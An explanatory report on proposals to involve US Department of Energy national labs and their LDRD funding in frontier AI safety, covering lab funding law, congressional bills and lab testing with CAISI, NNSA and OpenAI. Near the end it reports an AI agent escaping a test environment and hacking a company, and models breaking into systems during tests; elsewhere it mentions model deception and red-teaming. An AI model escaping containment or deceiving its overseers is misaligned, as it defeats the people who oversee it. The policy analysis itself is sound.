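# Proposals to use the US Department of Energy's national labs and their discretionary research money (LDRD) for frontier AI safety

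## What are the DOE national labs, and how does LDRD work?

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, whose research runs from particle physics to the upkeep of nuclear weapons. The oldest date from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Since 2023, think tanks, DOE officials and members of Congress have proposed that these labs also study, test or help regulate the most capable AI systems. One possible source of funding is Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) money, which each lab raises through a charge on its other work and spends on research of its own choosing. The labs spent $1.01 billion of LDRD money in fiscal 2025, according to DOE's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026).

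### Who owns and runs the labs

Contractors run 16 of the 17 labs, and DOE runs the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, itself. The 16 are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). Gallo's 2026 report for the Congressional Research Service, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, traces this arrangement to the Second World War. The government owns the site and sets the mission. A university, a nonprofit or a company formed for the purpose employs the scientists and doesn't have to follow many of the federal rules on pay and hiring. Operators can stay for decades. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, has worked under the same contract since 1964.

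An FFRDC gets closer access to government and company data than an ordinary contractor. In exchange, it must stay objective, avoid conflicts of interest and not use that access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts. It should also take on only work that neither the government nor the private sector could do as effectively. Critics call departures from that rule "mission creep". Gallo cites a DOE task force that warned in 1995 against treating new problem areas as "a license to expand" into fields that others already cover. The warning is somewhat relevant to AI, since private companies build the leading models.

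Each lab answers to one DOE office. The Office of Science oversees ten, which the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories* describes as ranging from single-purpose sites like Fermilab to broad ones such as Argonne. Much of their work is open, and outside scientists can apply to use their large instruments. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains US nuclear weapons, oversees Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. These three large labs do both classified and unclassified research. In fiscal 2025, NNSA paid for about 87% of the work at Los Alamos. Its share at Sandia was about 63%, because Sandia also did $1.3 billion of work for the Defense Department. The remaining four labs answer to other DOE offices.

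AI proposals often mention the labs' supercomputers, secure buildings and expert staff. Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan at Livermore can each perform more than a billion billion calculations a second. The labs also have people with security clearances and buildings where they can handle classified information. They employ specialists in nuclear, chemical and biological threats, whom an AI company would struggle to hire and could not legally brief on its own authority.

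The NNSA labs have the most of this secret expertise, but since December 2025 *Chapter 608* of the U.S. Code has let NNSA spend its money on AI research, AI programs and supporting computers only to support its nuclear security missions. The Office of Science labs do not face this restriction. NNSA's labs can still do wider national security work on AI if a body outside DOE pays the full cost, including utilities, and the work does not interfere with the nuclear mission.

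### What frontier AI safety work means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Proposals for the labs often do not distinguish between three activities that involve these models but need quite different staff.

Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers intend, even when nobody is checking. Researchers in the closely related field of interpretability study the numbers inside a model to work out how it arrives at an answer. Both fields draw on mathematics and computing, and most of the work needs no security clearance.

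Testing for dangerous capabilities is narrower and checks whether a model could help somebody do things like build a weapon or break into a power company's network. Secret knowledge matters here because a tester has to know the right recipe for a nerve agent to judge whether a model's recipe would work. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 to develop tests and standards for advanced models, and in June 2025 re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). DOE labs have worked with it through agreements and an interagency taskforce.

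DOE itself is most enthusiastic about using AI for science. Its Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, is meant to speed up research with AI, supercomputers and lab data. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Program Description* mentions a smaller LDRD project to build an AI assistant that helps chemists find ways to make energetic molecules, which are used in explosives and propellants. Work like this may make a lab better at AI without making any frontier model safer.

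Frontier AI safety work consists of research on making frontier models behave as intended and tests of whether they could cause serious harm. It does not include AI for science, even at a weapons lab.

### Following an LDRD dollar

LDRD money comes from the sponsors who pay for a lab's work. The sponsor is usually a DOE program office, but other federal agencies and private customers also buy work from the labs. In fiscal 2025 they bought about $4 billion of it, compared with $19.7 billion for DOE. Suppose the Defense Department orders a $1 million study from Sandia. At Sandia's fiscal 2025 LDRD rate of 5.48%, the study would contribute about $54,800 to the lab's LDRD pool. The same study at Oak Ridge would contribute about $30,700.

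A lab has to charge every customer the same rate for LDRD. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory, Plant, and Site Directed Research and Development* (2022), a chapter of its financial handbook, defines the base for calculating it as the lab's whole operating and capital equipment budget, including work for outsiders, minus large construction projects and LDRD itself. When one lab hires another, only the lab that does the work applies the charge, so nobody pays it twice.

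The cost proposal for an outside agency's work must show how much LDRD the agency will pay, and by funding the work the agency acknowledges that LDRD benefits it. In their report on the fiscal 2004 budget, House appropriators called this "too facile a solution" because only a little more than half of the outside agencies had told the committee's investigators that they could reliably certify that LDRD fit the terms of their own appropriations. Most signed anyway because they saw no real alternative.

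LDRD money that a lab raises from weapons funds must support DOE's national security mission, and LDRD money from the Department of Homeland Security must support that department's missions. The labs check this across all their projects together rather than one by one, which gives lab directors considerable discretion in choosing projects. Each lab sorts its projects by their relevance to defense, non-defense or homeland security work (a project can count under all three) and confirms that every group of customers got at least as much relevant research as it paid for.

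The labs choose LDRD projects through a yearly internal competition in which staff submit proposals, committees review them and the director approves the winners, according to *Lab-Directed R&D at the National Labs* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. IFP highlights a 2008 grant at Lawrence Berkeley to a team studying CRISPR, a bacterial immune system. Team member Jennifer Doudna later shared a Nobel Prize for turning it into a gene-editing tool. At Livermore, managers and senior scientists spend a combined 3,000 hours reviewing proposals. The lab funded 258 projects in fiscal 2024, including 150 ordinary exploratory research projects and 22 larger strategic initiatives.

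In August 2026, DOE's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), Order 413.2D, replaced the 2018 order that most writing on LDRD cites. Under the new order, a project must be at the forefront of science or technology and relevant to DOE's missions. It should normally be fairly small and last no more than 36 months. Individual researchers or small teams should have independently proposed a significant number of the selected projects, so a lab director would have difficulty committing all the LDRD money to one top-down program.

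The order also bars a lab from using LDRD money to supplement or replace a sponsor's money for a specific task the sponsor already pays for. A lab may not start an LDRD project that will need other funds to reach its technical goals, unless Congress has provided for that or the project is part of a technology-transfer agreement, such as a joint research deal with a company. Labs also may not use LDRD money to buy general-purpose equipment, unless the project clearly requires it and the lab has none to spare.

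Until 2026, DOE had to review and concur with each project before the lab could begin. Order 413.2D drops that step. The local DOE office now authorizes a lab's LDRD program as a whole, based on a plan that the lab must submit at least every five years, and its concurrence for individual projects "is not required". The change is part of a wider overhaul in which DOE revised or cancelled about 58 directives, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). The new order applies to each lab through its contract. Fermilab's contract incorporated it on August 18, according to Fermilab's *Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*.

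Critics had wanted something like this for years. In 2013, three think tanks with different politics complained that DOE officials "preapproved and double checked" decisions that belonged to research teams. But DOE had reasons for close oversight. In 2004, mishandled classified data and a laser accident that partly blinded a student led to a seven-month shutdown of Los Alamos, which cost $370 million.

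When a project ends, the lab files a report on it with DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. The Secretary of Energy also sends Congress a yearly account of LDRD spending, which the law requires by February 1. The account for fiscal 2025 is dated March 2026.

### The legal limits

Congress has changed the ceiling on LDRD several times. It set a 6% ceiling for labs with national security funding in the defense act for fiscal 1991, lowered it to 4% for fiscal 2000, restored it to 6% the next year, raised it to 8% for fiscal 2006 and returned it to 6% in 2014. Congress raised the ceiling to 8% because it was about to make LDRD projects pay their share of lab overhead, so the increase allowed less extra research money than it seems to. Congress has since barred labs from charging general and administrative overhead to LDRD.

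Two limits now matter, both in title 10 of the U.S. Code, where Congress moved them in December 2025:

- For all contractor-run labs, the Secretary of Energy may authorize LDRD of up to 6% of the funds that DOE makes available from the yearly energy and water appropriations (10 U.S.C. 6333).
- For the three NNSA labs, the Secretary must provide between 5% and 7% of what DOE gives them for national security activities (10 U.S.C. 6331). Older documents cite this band as 50 U.S.C. 2791.

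Neither provision refers to the other. Read together, they seem to give the NNSA labs a floor of 5% and, in practice, a ceiling of 6%, while the other contractor-run labs have the ceiling and no floor. This inference is slightly rough because the two percentages apply to different sums of money, but it fits what the labs do: all three NNSA labs charged between 5% and 6% in fiscal 2025. The uniform rate matters because a further provision bars a lab from charging any single program more than the legal maximum, so a lab cannot charge one customer less and make up the difference from another.

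The table gives the Department of Energy's figures for each lab in fiscal 2025, with the operators as Gallo lists them.

| Lab | DOE office | Operator | LDRD ($ million) | Rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandia | NNSA | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | 265.4 | 5.48% | 536 |
| Los Alamos | NNSA | Triad National Security | 227.3 | 5.54% | 443 |
| Lawrence Livermore | NNSA | Lawrence Livermore National Security | 176.8 | 5.92% | 247 |
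| Oak Ridge | Science | UT-Battelle | 65.4 | 3.07% | 217 |
| Pacific Northwest | Science | Battelle Memorial Institute | 47.4 | 2.99% | 229 |
| Argonne | Science | UChicago Argonne | 34.2 | 2.84% | 191 |
| Lawrence Berkeley | Science | University of California | 29.3 | 2.43% | 121 |
| Brookhaven | Science | Brookhaven Science Associates | 26.0 | 3.57% | 96 |
| SLAC | Science | Stanford University | 11.9 | 2.06% | 68 |
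| Princeton Plasma Physics | Science | Princeton University | 8.9 | 5.90% | 43 |
| Fermilab | Science | Fermi Forward Discovery Group | 3.0 | 0.74% | 28 |
| Thomas Jefferson | Science | Jefferson Science Associates | 2.9 | 1.39% | 15 |
| Ames | Science | Iowa State University | 2.7 | 3.92% | 16 |
| Idaho | Other | Battelle Energy Alliance | 57.7 | 2.93% | 156 |
| National Laboratory of the Rockies (formerly National Renewable Energy Laboratory) | Other | Alliance for Energy Innovation | 34.3 | 3.85% | 138 |
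| Savannah River | Other | Battelle Savannah River Alliance | 10.5 | 2.96% | 71 |
| National Energy Technology | Other | DOE | 3.1 | 1.13% | 33 |
| All 17 labs | | | 1,006.8 | 4.25% | 2,648 |

The 4.25% is LDRD as a share of the labs' combined cost base of $23.7 billion. The three NNSA labs account for two thirds of the money, partly because they are large and partly because they charge a higher rate. The legal floor explains some of that higher rate. IFP adds that their LDRD programs are better established than those of some smaller labs, and that the money helps them recruit scientists for work that is otherwise highly classified. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Pacific Northwest charge about 3%, roughly half the legal maximum. Princeton's plasma lab charges 5.90%, which is evidence that an Office of Science lab can go nearly to that maximum.

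## What have think tanks, DOE officials and legislators proposed that the labs do?

None of the main proposals for the labs relies on LDRD money. Those that specify a funding source call for a new appropriation from Congress. The proposed work varies widely, from building large scientific models to testing companies' models under threat of a fine.

### A joint project with the AI companies

In May 2023, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* that the government bring the leading AI companies into a single safety project. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and work together on alignment research. Officials based in DOE "or an alternative civilian agency such as NIST" would oversee them. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and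 Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

Hammond proposed three tiers of research, modeled on the safety levels of biology labs. Companies could freely do "green" work, which covered nearly all commercial products of the time. For "orange" work, such as developing models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, a company would disclose its plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. Companies could do "red" work, which meant very large training runs, only in government data centers with no connection to outside networks. Officials could roughly assign tiers by the amount of computing used, and lower the threshold as training methods improved.

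Hammond also wanted the government to spend "several billion dollars" on models more powerful than companies could yet afford to build, including some that might be dangerous. Researchers could then look for deception or power-seeking years before such models became cheap enough to sell. Hammond accepted that this might produce a superintelligence early, but preferred to take that risk under controlled conditions. The plan therefore depends heavily on the data center containing the model, but Hammond says little about how to ensure this beyond cutting the network connection.

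The proposal gives DOE a large role but doesn't mention the national labs. DOE's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office, a headquarters office, could oversee the data centers. Independent alignment groups such as Redwood Research would help set the research priorities or even run the project. The government has not set up anything like it.

### AI that the labs build themselves

The labs made their own proposal that summer in a 200-page report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security*. It was almost entirely about AI for science, according to Taylor's *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (2023). The labs wanted to build large models trained on scientific data, replace slow simulations with faster approximations, design materials, control particle accelerators and automate experiments. They also suggested using AI-generated designs as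 a starting point for new nuclear weapons. The closest the report came to safety was its complaint that nobody can tell how a model reached its answer, which makes the answer hard to check.

Rick Stevens, who ran computing research at Argonne and helped lead the report, took part in a briefing for the full Senate in July 2023. He said the program could be several times the size of the $1.8 billion Exascale Computing Project, which had paid for work on the labs' newest supercomputers, or even larger. But Congress had just capped federal spending, and both chambers proposed to cut DOE's computing research program by 5%, so supporters hoped for a special appropriation outside the caps.

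Stevens was asking Congress to put DOE in charge of a very large AI program, and he claimed a unique role for the department in developing AI for science and security. But he told one of DOE's advisory committees that some other body should probably take charge of monitoring and regulating AI.

DOE's 2024 version of the plan was the Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) initiative. In July 2024, Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced the *Department of Energy AI Act* to authorize it at $2.4 billion a year for five years. The annual amount is more than twice what all the labs spent on LDRD in fiscal 2025. Under the bill, the labs would have competed to host at least eight AI research centers, each receiving at least $30 million a year, and DOE would have hired and trained at least 500 new researchers.

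The bill dealt with safety in two places. One of FASST's four components was "safe and trustworthy" models, but most of the duties under it concerned building models and defending against threats. Research on reliability and alignment came fourth in a list of five. The bill also created a separate AI risk program, which DOE would run in consultation with defense, homeland security, intelligence and commerce officials. The bill required the program to classify most of the risks that frontier AI safety testers look for, from help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to models that deceive their operators or act on their own against human intentions.

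But the FASST bill reserved no money for its risk program. At full funding, it guaranteed at least $240 million a year for the research centers and at least $240 million for education and training, and left DOE to divide the rest. A Secretary of Energy with little interest in safety could have met its terms while spending very little on the risk program. The bill also gave DOE no power to make a company submit a model.

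Congress did not pass the bill before its session ended in January 2025. A year later, senators were trying again with a bill to use AI in the 17 labs for science, energy and national security (reynolitoresoor, *Senate Bill Seeks to Increase DOE's AI Adoption to Advance Scientific Discovery*, 2026). By then, DOE had started on much of the scientific agenda through the Genesis Mission.

The TEST AI Act, a more modest bill that Senator Ben Ray Luján introduced in 2023, would have had NIST work with DOE on testbeds, which are facilities for trying out AI systems and measuring their safety and reliability. The labs would have supplied computing and expertise, and NIST would have kept its usual role of developing measurement methods. This bill also lapsed in January 2025.

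### Mandatory testing

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went much further by introducing the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would give DOE 90 days to set up a testing program for advanced AI and require developers to take part.

The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations, or elementary calculations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This could become a problem fairly quickly, because better training methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with less computing. DOE could not lower the threshold by itself, as officials could under Hammond's proposal.

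The bill's requirements cover anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a covered system for commercial use, starting when a developer takes steps to begin a training run. If DOE asks, the developer must provide what the program needs, which may include the code, training data, model weights and details of how the developer built and trained the system. Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying, and deployment includes releasing the model for download. The penalty is at least $1 million per day of violation, with no maximum.

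The bill bars deployment only if a developer doesn't take part or doesn't hand over what DOE requests. It does not require a model to pass any test, nor does it let DOE block a release because of a bad result. DOE would give the company a formal report on the risks it found, but as the bill stands, the company could still release the model.

Under the bill, the tests would be classified, and "red teams" would attack a model as skillfully as a sophisticated criminal or foreign agent would. They would look for loss of control, deception of the model's developers, risks to infrastructure, and potential use as a weapon. The bill also covers "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", subjects on which weapons scientists have no special knowledge.

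Within 360 days, DOE would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing, monitoring AI hardware and whether a new agency should take over. DOE would also develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill places the program "within the Department of Energy" but never names the national labs. DOE would very likely use them, but it could hire someone else. The bill authorizes no money and does not specify how DOE should protect the model weights it collects, though a government store of the most capable American models would be an obvious target for foreign spies. Congress enacted the limit on NNSA's AI spending three months after the senators introduced the bill, and that limit would probably also stop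 DOE from paying for the broader tests out of the weapons labs' nuclear budget.

### Hazard levels for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document, proposes a common hazard scale so that companies no longer decide for themselves which of their models are dangerous and how much protection they need. NIST, the DOE labs and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together and publish it within six months. Each level would have required safeguards. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would check them against real incidents.

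This is modeled on DOE's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set for labs that handle pathogens. Hammond's colored tiers used much the same idea. AI would be harder to classify than nuclear facilities, which DOE sorts largely by how much radioactive material they hold, a quantity an inspector can measure. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing that went into a model, which is a poor measure of what the model can do. The agencies would have to rely on capability tests instead, and somebody would have to keep those tests up to date.

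Under the framework, federal examiners would also work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, as bank supervisors do inside large banks. They would have full access to the models and could check safeguards during development. The document does not specify which agency would employ them. The labs' only stated role is to write the hazard scale, so they would help write the rules but would not have to enforce them. A third part of the plan would require defense contractors to disclose known risks in military AI, with civil penalties for hiding them.

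### Plans that put the work in Commerce

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, would build up CAISI instead. Its memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger "CAISI+" that would stay in the Commerce Department, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, pay for alignment research and warn the President directly about severe AI threats. By the memo's estimate, this would cost $67-155 million a year, plus $155-275 million to set up. In mid-2025, CAISI had about $10 million a year, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart received.

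In this plan, DOE would supply computing power to CAISI+. CAISI+ would first borrow classified computers at the labs for sensitive tests while it built its own facility, cut off from outside networks and hardened against attacks by foreign governments. Once the facility was built, CAISI+ would use the labs' computers mainly as extra capacity for less sensitive work.

Most congressional activity in 2026 has followed the same pattern. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would write CAISI into law as part of Commerce. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* gives CAISI's budget as $100 million a year, well within the running costs the Federation of American Scientists estimated. Under the draft, licensed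 independent organizations would audit the developers of frontier models.

The draft's provisions on the center give DOE only a small part. The Commerce Secretary must consult the secretaries of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, as well as the White House science office, when setting up the center. The center would work on security guidelines with NIST's own laboratories and, where appropriate, the Defense Department and intelligence agencies. The draft doesn't list DOE as a partner in that work, although the center would also examine safeguards against using AI to develop nuclear weapons. Elsewhere, the draft includes a program of AI testbeds with coordination between agencies, much like the one in the TEST AI Act.

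Many observers thought the full draft was unlikely to get out of committee, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Parts of it have moved forward as separate bills. On June 25, the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In July, House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) traces the act to the same draft.

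By mid-September, Congress had essentially no chance of acting on AI before the November midterm elections, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to regulate the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic AI risks (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*). The same committee received the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which has not become law. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

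### DOE or Commerce?

The best argument for moving the program to DOE is its labs' classified knowledge of weapons. That knowledge matters a great deal when testing AI models for nuclear risks, and NIST could not easily replace it. Anthropic worked with NNSA and the labs on a filter for dangerous nuclear questions, and credited the result to the government's expertise in the subject and industry's technical skill. But Commerce can borrow DOE's experts without moving the program, and already does through the TRAINS taskforce and an agreement with DOE.

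The labs' supercomputers are a fairly weak reason to test frontier models there. The Federation of American Scientists cites an estimate that a secure cluster for testing would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, while Meta used 16,000 to train one of its Llama models. Testers mainly need a place where nobody can steal the model weights, and DOE has an advantage because it already runs classified computing sites. Large machines would matter much more for a plan like Hammond's, in which the government trains frontier models itself.

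Most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, which is a common objection to DOE. The shortage is especially serious for alignment and interpretability research, but Commerce faces it too. DOE's contractor-run labs may find it easier to recruit because they have freedom over pay and hiring, while the Federation of American Scientists is asking for special hiring powers for CAISI+. Neither DOE nor Commerce is likely to match what a leading AI company pays.

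DOE also promotes AI. The Department of Energy AI Act would have tasked new DOE lab centers with maintaining the country's "competitive advantage" in AI while the same department assessed the risks. The Atomic Energy Commission, from which DOE inherited its weapons labs, had a similar dual role. It both promoted and licensed nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up, largely because the two roles conflicted, and moved licensing to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

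This objection is a weak reason to favor Commerce, because Commerce promotes AI too. Under the Obernolte-Trahan draft, CAISI would both "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption" of AI and measure its risks to national security. Anyone seriously concerned about the conflict between promoting AI and assessing its risks should probably prefer an independent regulator to either department.

Licensing AI models would also be new to DOE, as Stevens seemed to recognize in 2023. The department does regulate some private companies, since it sets efficiency standards for appliances and authorizes natural gas exports. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill partly avoids the issue by requiring companies to cooperate with tests and leaving licensing for later. A harder problem is that contractors run nearly all the labs. Their scientists could test a model and report the results, but a federal official would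 have to decide whether to fine the company or stop a release. If another agency makes that decision, the labs can do the testing without DOE having to regulate AI.

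## What safety testing have the labs done with the AI Safety Institute and others?

The labs have helped test frontier models since 2024, mainly for nuclear and biological dangers, but they have published little of what they found. NNSA has tested Anthropic's models, Los Alamos has run a biology experiment with OpenAI, and ten labs have joined a taskforce that AISI set up. The government assigned its newest tests, which measure how well a model can hack, to the National Security Agency (NSA) instead.

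### What the 2023 executive order left behind

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave DOE 270 days to plan AI testbeds and tools for evaluating AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to check whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy security threats. DOE also had to develop guardrails against those threats.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, so DOE no longer had to build the tools. Three days later, he told agencies to review what they had done under the order. But DOE had already signed an agreement with Commerce that runs until 2029 and had joined the taskforce, which was still growing in May 2026.

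DOE also still has AI testbeds. *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* describes systems for open, controlled and classified data, which would suit sensitive tests of models. However, DOE presents them largely as a way to find fast and secure AI hardware, with chips from companies such as Cerebras and Groq. The same machines could run safety tests, but somebody would have to design and pay for the tests.

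### The agreement with Commerce

The Departments of Energy and Commerce signed a memorandum of understanding in July and August 2024 and announced it on October 30. According to Morgan Lewis' *Energy and Commerce Departments Sign Pact to Evaluate AI Safety* (2024), Commerce, acting through NIST, leads evaluations of models for risks to national security and public safety. It also negotiates with AI companies to get both departments access to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed in August to let AISI examine major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

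DOE's role in the agreement is to provide expertise and computing. It intends to arrange joint work between Commerce and the labs, and to tell Commerce which supercomputers and testbeds are available, including classified cloud systems for people with clearances. The Department of Energy's *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) lists classified tests for chemical and biological risks as a main focus. The departments also planned to work on technology that protects personal and commercial data.

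The memorandum commits neither department to much. Each only "intends to" do what is on its list. DOE offers Commerce information about its testbeds but does not promise time on them, and the text mentions only a "best effort within existing processes" to meet requests (Department of Energy, 2024).

If CAISI or another outside body wanted an NNSA lab to test a model for chemical risks, it would probably have to pay for the work because of the limit on NNSA's AI spending. CAISI's mid-2025 budget would not have covered much of this testing.

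### The TRAINS taskforce

AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce in November 2024 and chaired it. The other founding members were DOE, the Defense Department (including NSA), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists the ten labs that DOE brought in: the three NNSA labs, Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Savannah River. Most of the DOE labs not on the list are smaller or more specialized, such as Fermilab.

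The TRAINS taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members agreed to develop tests together, assess risks and run joint red-teaming exercises. The published list is open-ended but does not mention loss of control, which many alignment researchers worry about most. By May 2026, CAISI led the taskforce and more than ten agencies took part, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

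Pacific Northwest sent Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist who leads a group on AI literacy at the lab, and Nathan Hodas, who leads its investment in generative AI, to the taskforce. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PNNL Joins the Testing Risks of AI for National Security Taskforce* (2024), Baweja expected the taskforce to evaluate models before companies deployed them and determine whether people could use them for harm. Hodas hoped to learn which safeguards new models might need.

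Those were plans, and no TRAINS test results attributed to a particular lab appear to be public, so it's hard to know how much testing the ten labs have done through the taskforce, or whether some mostly attend meetings.

### Testing Claude for nuclear risks

The best-documented work began outside TRAINS. In April 2024, NNSA started red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would give people dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that was due to run through February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because they were sensitive.

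After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list in a form it could legally share. Anthropic then used it to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations automatically.

NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so Anthropic generated artificial prompts to test the classifier, and NNSA checked whether it had labeled them correctly. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

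Those three percentages imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a perfect score on 80 prompts is statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 4%. Nearly all real conversations are harmless, so even a much lower rate could produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

After Anthropic deployed the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. Anthropic resolved these false alarms with a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic has not given an error rate for real use.

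### Biology at Los Alamos

In July 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory and OpenAI announced a study of how well AI models can help people carry out biology experiments. A model that can describe every step of an experiment may still be unable to guide a beginner through it. OpenAI said the lab's new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group would lead the study. The announcement described using GPT-4o, which can process images and speech, to help experts carry out a safe procedure and fix problems as they arose.

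The pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (December 2025), tested beginners with a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The participants were Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology lab. They had to insert a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli*, get the bacteria to make a small protein and have a mass spectrometer confirm the result. One group could use the model, while a control group had only the internet. The comparison matters because beginners can already learn a good deal from websites and videos, and the danger from AI is what it adds to that.

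Los Alamos National Laboratory identifies the protein as insulin. It concluded that the study shows ways AI can improve beginners' skills for both useful and malicious purposes. But a pilot is weak evidence about the size of the effect, and employees of a weapons lab may be better than most people at following technical instructions, even if they have never handled bacteria.

Studies like this are also slow. They can take months to plan and run, and almost a year and a half passed between the announcement and the paper. AI companies release several models in that time. Such experiments can improve understanding of what AI adds to a beginner's skills, but they are too slow for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

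In an August 2026 fact sheet, Los Alamos still lists evaluating AI's "reliability, safety, and security" among its aims, along with building "frontier-class" models with its weapons testing data (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026).

### Oak Ridge's security center

Oak Ridge set up its Center for AI Security Research in 2023. Its founding director, Edmon Begoli, told The Washington Times (2024) that a badly aligned AI system could become so widespread that nobody could remove it, and could do great harm without malice. Begoli praised the safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic, but argued that companies focus on threats to their own products, while a national lab can look at dangers to the whole country.

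The center's tools deal with more immediate problems. Lantern helps researchers study adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately feeds an AI system misleading inputs. Photon is meant to evaluate large numbers of models on the lab's supercomputers, because agencies need assessments within weeks and human experts can take months. The center's partners include the Department of Homeland Security, the Air Force Research Lab and the military research agency DARPA, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOE Accelerates AI Research to Defend Critical Infrastructure*. Neither interview includes results for a named frontier model.

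Begoli also said the center's biggest challenge was keeping up with published research, "not having some secret knowledge". This somewhat weakens the usual case for the labs, since their classified expertise is much less useful for studying how AI models fail.

### The 2026 cyber tests

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It calls for a new kind of federal test, a classified process to measure how well frontier models can hack. The director of NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

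The administration had finalized its voluntary AI safety tests by August 3, as Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The White House did not immediately explain what the tests measured or how it would report the results. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

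The order gives neither DOE nor its labs a named role. The Treasury, NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they must consult Commerce through NIST. DOE could take part only as one of the "other agencies, as appropriate", or perhaps indirectly through TRAINS. This arrangement is reasonable for hacking tests, since NSA specializes in breaking into and protecting computers, but it leaves the labs peripheral to the government's most prominent testing program.

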